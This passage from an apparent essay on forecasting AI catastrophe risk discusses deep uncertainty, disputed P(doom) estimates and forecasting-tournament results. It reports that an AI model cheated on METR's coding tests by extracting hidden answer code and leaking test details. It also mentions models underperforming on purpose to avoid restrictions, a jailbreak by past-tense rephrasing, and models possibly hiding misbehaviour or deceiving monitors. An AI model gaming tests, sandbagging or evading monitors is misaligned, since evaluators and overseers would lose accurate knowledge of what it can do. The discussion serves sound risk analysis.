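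Duijf applies his results to citizens' assemblies. He estimates from research on voters that the average citizen is right less than 80 per cent of the time on political questions, and probably less than 70 per cent. Experts won in the corresponding settings of his model, so he concludes that small assemblies should favour expertise over diversity if only the quality of decisions matters. He acknowledges that he hasn't fitted the model rigorously to real citizens, and that political or moral reasons may outweigh this argument. The comparison also favours the experts because Duijf could calculate each member's chance of being right and pick the best nine, which a government without track records could not do.

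### What has to replace the common score

A group that averages its members' estimates doesn't need a shared way to score answers, but the estimates must contain information about the question and their errors must offset each other. Someone also has to be able to check whether both conditions hold. This is easy with rain forecasts, because there is a new result every day. After a year, anyone can work out how accurate each forecaster is and how often any two are wrong on the same day, then give less weight to those who add nothing.

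Landemore considers the objection that it is hard to see politics as a prediction game when no mechanism verifies the predictions. Without such a mechanism, a group can still average its predictions, and the diversity prediction theorem still holds. But the group has little reason to believe that its average is close to the truth, or that one panel is better than another.

For an event that can happen only once, even resolution (the point at which people can check a forecast against what happened) provides little of this evidence. Suppose the date the three forecasts apply to passes without a catastrophe. The forecaster who said 2 per cent gave this outcome a probability of 0.98, and the one who said 30 per cent gave it 0.70, so the result favours the lower forecast by only 1.4 to 1. Someone who had found the two equally credible should now put a probability of 58 per cent on the lower one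 being right. A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by 15 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it. Evidence that could improve the estimate in time has to come from questions that resolve sooner, parts of the problem that people can already check, or a method of scoring forecasts before they resolve.

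## Which questions about AI catastrophe have a shared score

Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 and 30 per cent probably also disagree about smaller questions, such as how capable a new model is or whether a safeguard works. Anyone can check the answers to some of these questions within a day, but others are almost as hard to check as the probability of catastrophe itself. The diversity argument may therefore apply to some questions about AI risk and not to others.

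### Risk, deep uncertainty and disagreement

A gambler rolling a fair die knows that each face has a probability of 1/6, and a car insurer can estimate the probability of an accident from the records of thousands of similar drivers. Both face ordinary risk. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a different situation, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies Knight's idea to the risks of the most advanced AI. The paper also adds a harder case, which John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty", where people can't even think of all the events that matter.

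Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, give a broader definition of deep uncertainty. They were writing for the research institute RAND about policies whose effects last for decades. Uncertainty is deep if analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, at least one of these:

- which model describes the forces that will shape the outcome
- how probable the different values of the important variables are
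- how good or bad the possible outcomes would be

Decision-making under such conditions has since become its own field, and Vincent Marchau and colleagues edited a standard volume on it in 2019. People who plan for AI emergencies also draw on this field. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), for example, cites both that volume and the RAND book.

We can't tell whether uncertainty is deep just from whether people disagree. Two people might disagree about whether 8,633 is a prime number, but multiplying 89 by 97 settles it. Everyone on a panel could agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent and still have no model or data to support the figure.

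AI catastrophe seems to meet all three parts of the definition. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, reports that researchers dispute the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters. They have become better at writing scenarios but have few methods for estimating the scenarios' probabilities or comparing their importance. People also disagree about how to value the outcomes, for instance how much worse extinction would be than a collapse from which humanity recovered.

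People can still express a belief under deep uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing it with something familiar. An assessor who gives a probability of 25 to 50 per cent means that the event is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss. Others can then understand what she believes, but they cannot check whether she is right, because the future of AI cannot be repeated a thousand times like a coin toss.

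### Five questions about AI risk

Recognising a better answer requires a standard for judging answers, people who accept that standard, and a way to apply it before the group has to decide. The main questions about AI risk differ on all these points:

| Question | Is there a standard? | Do people share it? | Can they apply it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this attack or flaw work? | Yes: the attack succeeds or fails | Mostly | Yes, but a failed attack doesn't show that the system is safe |
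| How capable is this model? | Yes: its results on set tasks | Partly: testers can differ on what counts as success | Yes, but the results may not carry over to real use |
| Would this safeguard hold in a more capable system? | Yes: whether it holds once the system exists | Mostly | No: nobody has built the system |
| How probable is a catastrophe by a given date? | A weak one: whether it happens | Partly: people define catastrophe differently | No, and after an extinction nobody could |
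| How much risk is acceptable? | None that evidence alone can supply | No: people weigh lives, benefits and freedom differently | No: they can only bargain, vote or agree on a limit |

Searching for flaws in AI systems comes closest to the task in Hong and Page's model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes many such flaws. For example, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A linguist might think of this when a security engineer wouldn't, and could quickly show the engineer that it works. Several AI companies already pay outsiders who report flaws. The make-up of a "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can also affect which risks it finds, which is a good reason to vary the membership.

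A red team that finds nothing learns much less than one that finds a successful attack. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because flaws often escape notice, especially if the team has little access or money. The group can recognise a successful attack, but it can't recognise when a system is safe. When Laughlin's groups tried to work out rules about playing cards, they were similarly better at rejecting wrong hypotheses than at finding correct ones.

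### A measurement with three results

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure the capability of an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. That length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

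METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts:

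| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Leave it out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) | Several of the most informative long tasks then have no data |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Finding a hidden answer isn't the same as solving the task |

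The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all the estimates are based on the same attempts. How cheating is counted also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer places GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, when cheating counts as failure, but GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead if cheating counted as success. Similarly, the ranking of the solvers in Romaniega's example changed when solver 2's scores replaced the original ones.

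Testers could avoid the dispute by adopting a convention, such as METR's existing one of counting cheating as failure. But a shared convention doesn't make the score correct, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, including the one its own convention produces. Someone who wants to know how well the model writes honest software may prefer to count cheating as failure, while someone worried about break-ins may think that finding a hidden answer is the skill to measure.

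METR still concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models and wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. This less precise conclusion is probably more reliable than any of the three estimates, but it isn't fully independent of OpenAI, which supplied the other scores and had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, and it warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

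Even if people agree on how to count successes, test results don't reliably predict what a model does in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, extra training to make language models sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable versions. In other experiments, models did worse on tests of their abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A group that chose between models by their test scores could therefore prefer the worse one, even if every member read the scores correctly.

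### Safeguards for systems that nobody has built

A safeguard on a future system will either hold or fail, and people with very different views of AI would mostly accept the result. Until the system exists, they have to judge the safeguard from tests on weaker systems. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed work published before December 2025, find the evidence still insufficient to determine whether and how the abilities and tendencies of today's AI would lead to a loss of human control.

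More tests on current models may not settle this, because people can read the same result in opposite ways. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could notice and report this cheating, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR says it could become *more* concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. METR thinks that finding out whether the safeguards worked or the model is hiding its misbehaviour requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which the usual pre-release tests don't provide.

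A developer who deploys a more capable system will learn something about the safeguard but, unlike a solver on Hong and Page's ring, may learn it too late to go back. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted early may not work or may do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A varied panel can suggest more safeguards to try, but it can't run the test that would show which one works.

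### What makes the probability so hard to check

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider it implausible that humans will lose control of AI, while others find even human extinction plausible. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. These are differences of judgment rather than values, so evidence could in principle resolve them.

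Some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because people often estimate different things. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, can refer to extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation. There is no standard method for calculating it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes and warns against directly combining estimates that differ in outcome, period or starting conditions. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 4 per cent. Another thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will build superintelligent AI by then, and puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent if that happens and zero if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is also 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), but a survey that recorded her answer as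 20 per cent would show a fivefold difference between them.

Even with a precise definition, comparable cases would be hard to find. An insurer can look at other drivers, but humanity has no record of other civilisations that built such machines. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers using data on deaths that AI has already caused. There are too few to show a reliable trend. Any trend would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future technology people are worried about.

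Waiting doesn't help much either, as the forecasts of 2 and 30 per cent showed. If the forecasts are 1 per cent and one in a million, a period that passes without a catastrophe favours the lower one by only 1.01 to 1. It would take about 300 separate periods of the same kind, all without a catastrophe, to favour it by 20 to 1. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it is a collapse, the survivors may not know which forecast was right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a description of the state of the world can't by itself establish that the damage is irreversible.

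A forecast can also change what happens. If a government believes the person who says 30 per cent and prevents the catastrophe, her forecast will look too high, although it may have been a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Astronomers can avoid this problem by estimating the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody tries to divert it. A commenter on an essay about AI forecasts doubted that anyone could define a similar baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making a good product.

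### The case against using these probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) are concerned about governments restricting people's freedom because of a probability estimate. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, or in principle to giving a unique event a probability. But they think a government owes the public an explanation for restricting their freedom, and that a forecaster can justify an estimate in only three ways.

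The first basis for a forecast is induction from similar past events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a comparison always takes some intuition, so AI differs from other subjects only in degree. A car insurer's estimate might change by about 20 per cent depending on which past accidents it uses, which is an acceptable variation for an insurer. To estimate the chance that Greece would leave the euro, a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is informative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

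The second is deduction from a theory, which works for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory connects technical progress and government policy to the loss of control over AI.

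That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates guesses, and note that those from a large forecasting tournament differed by a factor of at least 100. They also argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whether she exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong on only one question in 100, by at most one percentage point.

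The difference between F and G barely affects their scores under two common scoring rules. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the Brier score is the forecast's squared error. F's average advantage per question is on the order of 0.01² under the logarithmic rule and 0.01³ under the Brier rule, while the scores have a variance of about 0.1 from one question to the next. For the advantage to exceed this noise, F and G need on the order of 1/0.01⁴ questions (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule and 1/0.01⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier rule.

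These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different sets of questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would cancel out on the 99 per cent of questions where their forecasts are identical. About 100,000 questions would then give F a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G under either rule, and only the 1,000 or so with a true probability below 1 per cent would affect the comparison. Exaggeration of rare risks is therefore detectable in practice, though with difficulty, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Their argument still has some merit, because skill at forecasting 1,000 rare floods and bank failures may not carry over to AI. The lack of comparable cases is the main obstacle to both estimating AI risk and grading the forecaster.

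Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that averaging helps, since most forecasters may share the same biases. AI researchers often chose their field because they believe AI can change the world, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose a biased election forecaster, but forecasters of AI catastrophe get no such correction. Shared biases matter for Hong and Page's result about prediction because it needs errors that offset each other. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't establish whether the shared biases make estimates too high or too low. They set aside reasons for underestimating the risk because they hold that people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. That is a political principle, not evidence about whether the estimates are too high.

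One of their arguments for an upward bias is also weaker than it looks. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. In a footnote they specify the mean. If she thinks 0.1 and 10 per cent are equally likely to be right, the mean is about 5 per cent. That is her own probability for the event, so she isn't exaggerating by reporting it.

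### What forecasters replied

Forecasters and others replied within weeks. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique and rare events are useful in general and potentially useful for policy. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they make forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately, and they complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. It is easier to hold someone to a number than to a phrase such as "a serious risk". But the track record she describes is for predicting AI progress, and a person could predict AI systems' test scores well for years without being any better at judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

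*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the view that a probability expresses a degree of belief and that people should revise it as evidence arrives. On this view, anyone who has to act under uncertainty has some degree of belief, even if they never write it down. This is a good answer to someone who thinks unique events can't have probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that they can. They object that beliefs about the probability of AI catastrophe have too little evidence behind them to justify coercing people who don't share them.

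Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or effects on the economy, because these resolve sooner and happen more often. But a question that people can score may not be the one they care about. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy. A vaguer question about "general intelligence" would be closer to what governments want to know, but people might never agree on whether the answer was yes.

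### How much risk to accept

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They think restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high.

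*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, starts from the same lack of reliable probabilities but reaches the opposite policy. It applies legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which covers dangers whose probabilities nobody can assign. The paper argues that the worst outcome of AI development would be so bad that the principle justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence. The two sides would give similar answers about whether P(doom) is a reliable number, but they disagree about who should bear the consequences of being wrong, which is the third part of Lempert and colleagues' definition.

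Even with a reliable probability of catastrophe, people could disagree about how to judge it. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put P(doom) at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. AI companies decide for themselves which risks to accept when they release a model, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate these decisions beforehand.

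Starting from the decision may be easier than starting from the probability. A researcher who commented on the newsletter of Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, argued that P(doom) matters only as it bears on particular decisions, so people should first work out at what level of risk they would act differently. If a government would require a certain safety test at any risk above 0.1 per cent, it would require the test whether it believed an adviser who put the risk at 1 per cent or one who put it at 20. If it would stop AI development only at a risk above 10 per cent, its decision would depend on which adviser it believed. Someone still has to choose these thresholds, and the advisers' knowledge of AI gives them no special authority to do so.

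### Ranking estimates without knowing the truth

A defender of the diversity argument could reply that people don't need to know the true probability to recognise a better estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's own opening example supports this. They imagine announcing an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years, and expect every reader to reject it, which readers can do without waiting ten years or having data on earlier landings. People can also find some errors by reasoning. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent by 2050 but 3 per cent by 2100 must be wrong about at least one figure, because the longer period includes the shorter.

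Evidence can rule out some of the reasons behind an estimate too. If a person's estimate is low because she assumes AI will never complete coding tasks that take people more than an hour, METR's results should change her mind. The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are far apart, but even the bottom of the lowest interval is 5 hours. Members of a varied group are more likely to notice one another's hidden assumptions. As with the distance from New York to Cleveland, the group can discard some guesses even if it can't work out the answer.

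Such ranking becomes much harder once the obvious errors are gone. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, and both learn of a new incident that they consider twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, both should double their odds, which raises their estimates to about 2 and 33 per cent. Both have then responded correctly to the same evidence, but it gives neither a reason to adopt the other's estimate.

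They may also disagree about what the incident means. If the first person thinks it is half as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, perhaps because it shows that monitoring works, her estimate falls to about 0.5 per cent while the other person's still rises to 33 per cent. METR's two readings of a well-behaved model allow this kind of disagreement. Laughlin and Ellis's first condition for demonstrating an answer was an agreed system for working it out, and these two people don't have one.

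They could make progress by looking for the testable part of their disagreement. Perhaps the second person's estimate is higher because she expects models to deceive the software that monitors them, and the first person doubts that they can. Researchers can test this on current models, and other members of a diverse group may suggest attacks that neither person had thought of. If the attacks succeed, the first person should concede that models can deceive today's monitors, but can still consistently maintain that developers will have better ones by the time a model is dangerous.

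## Whether debate and track records reveal the better estimate

If people can recognise a better estimate of AI risk when they hear it, well-informed people who disagree should move towards it in a long discussion, as Laughlin's groups did with the letter puzzles. If discussion doesn't settle the question, a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects might show whose estimate to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has tested both ideas.

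### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar, who analysed the results with the institute, says the participants deliberated in four stages. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that teams competing for money prizes would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and converge on good estimates. The diversity argument would lead us to expect the same.

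Experts and superforecasters did not converge on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as much. For all AI catastrophes, including those short of extinction, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for nuclear and biological risks, but the gap was much wider for AI.

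*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither side materially changed the other's views. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, an earlier proposal for tournaments of this kind, had warned that debates about the distant future tend to stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims.

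Critics had simpler explanations. The tournament asked 172 questions, so participants could spend only part of their time on AI. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, suggested that many of them were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed no one with much expertise in machine learning.

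### Two camps and one main question

The institute designed its next study partly to test these explanations. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

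The sceptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested some of the concerned participants.

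The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on the case for concern and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators joined most of these calls and stepped in on the forum when a discussion turned combative.

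The forecasts changed as follows:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But little of this change was due to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six said they had changed their forecasts because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and one gave no reason.

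Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised hers only to correct a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell. To get from 0.12 to 20 per cent by Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, and none of them found anything said in eight weeks close to that strong.

The camps also disagreed about catastrophes that would leave survivors. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1 per cent and the concerned group's was 32 per cent. They agreed much more about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Asked whether AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within a thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per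 cent chance and the concerned group 40 per cent. Both groups also thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in nearly all economically relevant fields.

Timing accounts for much of the disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

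### How much an answer by 2030 would settle

Participants also looked for "cruxes", which in this study meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts most. The best one for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments, would take such a demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would worry less if no such system appeared after years of further progress.

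Even so, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

Resolving a crux can leave much of the gap between two forecasters in place. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose a concerned forecaster would say 30 per cent if a dangerous ability appears and 10 per cent if it doesn't. She thinks the two equally likely, so she says 20 per cent now. A sceptic would say 10 per cent if the ability appears and zero if it doesn't, and he gives it one chance in ten, so he says 1 per cent now. If the ability doesn't appear, the gap between them falls from 19 points to 10.

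If the sceptic also thinks the ability has an even chance of appearing, his estimate today is 5 per cent, and the two forecasters are 15 points apart. After the answer they will be either 20 or 10 points apart, so the expected gap is still 15. Two people can expect a crux to bring them closer only if they disagree about what its answer will be. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the near future while disagreeing about extinction, so an early answer could settle little of their disagreement.

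The camps also wanted to know different things. The concerned group cared most about questions of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and about demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. People often argue about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities, but these mattered little to either group's forecast. So an answer that changed one camp's forecast would often leave the other's unchanged.

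The 5 per cent figure depends on participants' predictions of what they would believe after an event that hadn't happened, and those predictions may be wrong. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, but they might still have missed a better one. The figure is therefore a rough measure of how much these 22 people expected to learn by 2030, which may differ from how much they do learn.

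### Which forecasts proved accurate

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four concerned progress in AI. Three of these were about scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

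| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. The four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected, and that could explain all four. It is safer to treat them as closer to one observation, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps 2 or 3 to 1. Four independent results would favour it by about 65 to 1.

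This matters somewhat to the argument about risk, since the concerned participants gave higher estimates partly because they expected very capable AI sooner. But none of the four questions tested whether companies could keep such systems under control.

The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Perhaps experts tend to expect faster progress in technology than superforecasters do, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on hydrogen. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

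The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The forecasters' records so far are therefore almost no help in choosing between the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

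This doesn't prove that skill at forecasting is irrelevant to AI risk. Results on 38 questions measure anyone's skill only roughly, which can hide a real correlation. The questions may also have rewarded people for assuming that the world changes slowly. Individual forecasters beat neither a simple rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow trends or about unlikely events that didn't happen. The two camps disagree about whether the assumption of slow change holds for AI.

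The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a good result for averaging on questions that resolve. It is less clear what a median would mean for existential catastrophe. In the 2023 study, the highest final forecast among the sceptics was 2 per cent and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4, so the median of all 22 forecasts was about 2.2 per cent. No participant gave that forecast, and the median would have been different if the institute had invited 15 people from one camp and seven from the other. Karger, the institute's research director, also acknowledges in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both groups might be wrong.

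More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to 1. The institute also plans to check whether people whose five-to-eight-year forecasts prove accurate have different views on existential risk, and it has announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly.

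### Explanations for the stalemate

The stalemate looks odd in light of a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains it, fully rational people must hold the same probability if they start with identical prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. The sceptics and the concerned participants knew each other's probabilities and still disagreed, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed, but the theorem doesn't show which.

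Lack of time is probably not the main reason the two camps still disagreed. The sceptics spent 80 hours on the question, after months in the tournament, and their median rose by 0.02 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each camp could summarise the other's case well. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, both camps mentioned that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't explain much of the disagreement, though someone might still need years of work in machine learning to judge the arguments properly.

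The choice of participants may explain more. The institute recruited sceptics whose estimates had stayed below 1 per cent throughout the tournament, which excluded anyone the usual arguments could easily persuade. It chose concerned participants partly for their ability to present their side's views. The study is informative about committed people who disagree strongly, but an undecided audience might have changed its estimates more.

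Karger and colleagues favour an explanation based on weak feedback. They suggest that confirmation bias grows as forecasters face less risk of being embarrassed by events. In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-term forecasts.

That pattern fits the explanation, but it fits others too. More data are available for questions about next year than for questions about 2100, and good data would bring forecasts closer together even if nobody feared embarrassment. Sceptics can also look for evidence that confirms their view, and they are no more likely to be embarrassed early by a low forecast for 2100 than other people are by a high one.

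Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of a deeper difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Such a difference would also affect views on other subjects, and in the tournament the experts did give higher estimates for every extinction risk.

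People may also differ in how they turn ignorance into a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. 1/6 is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, but you might say 4/6 if they ask whether one could. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, not from chance. So two forecasters could agree on every fact and still give very different probabilities, because one counts only the dangers that the evidence supports and the other counts all those it hasn't ruled out.

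Stubbornness, which is common in this kind of study, could also explain a stalemate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. If researchers often keep their theories after running experiments together, we can't conclude from a stalemate alone that a question has no recognisable answer. But stubbornness doesn't fit the concerned group very well. When governments reacted to GPT-4, several of its members revised their forecasts within weeks, though they hardly responded to the sceptics.

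Loyalty to a group may also have played a part. For both camps, one of the most informative questions was whether people on their own side would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants trust their peers' reasoning, so a change of mind among those peers would suggest that important new evidence had emerged. Relying on peers in this way is sensible if they have looked at the evidence themselves, but if they are all waiting for each other, none of them will change their mind.

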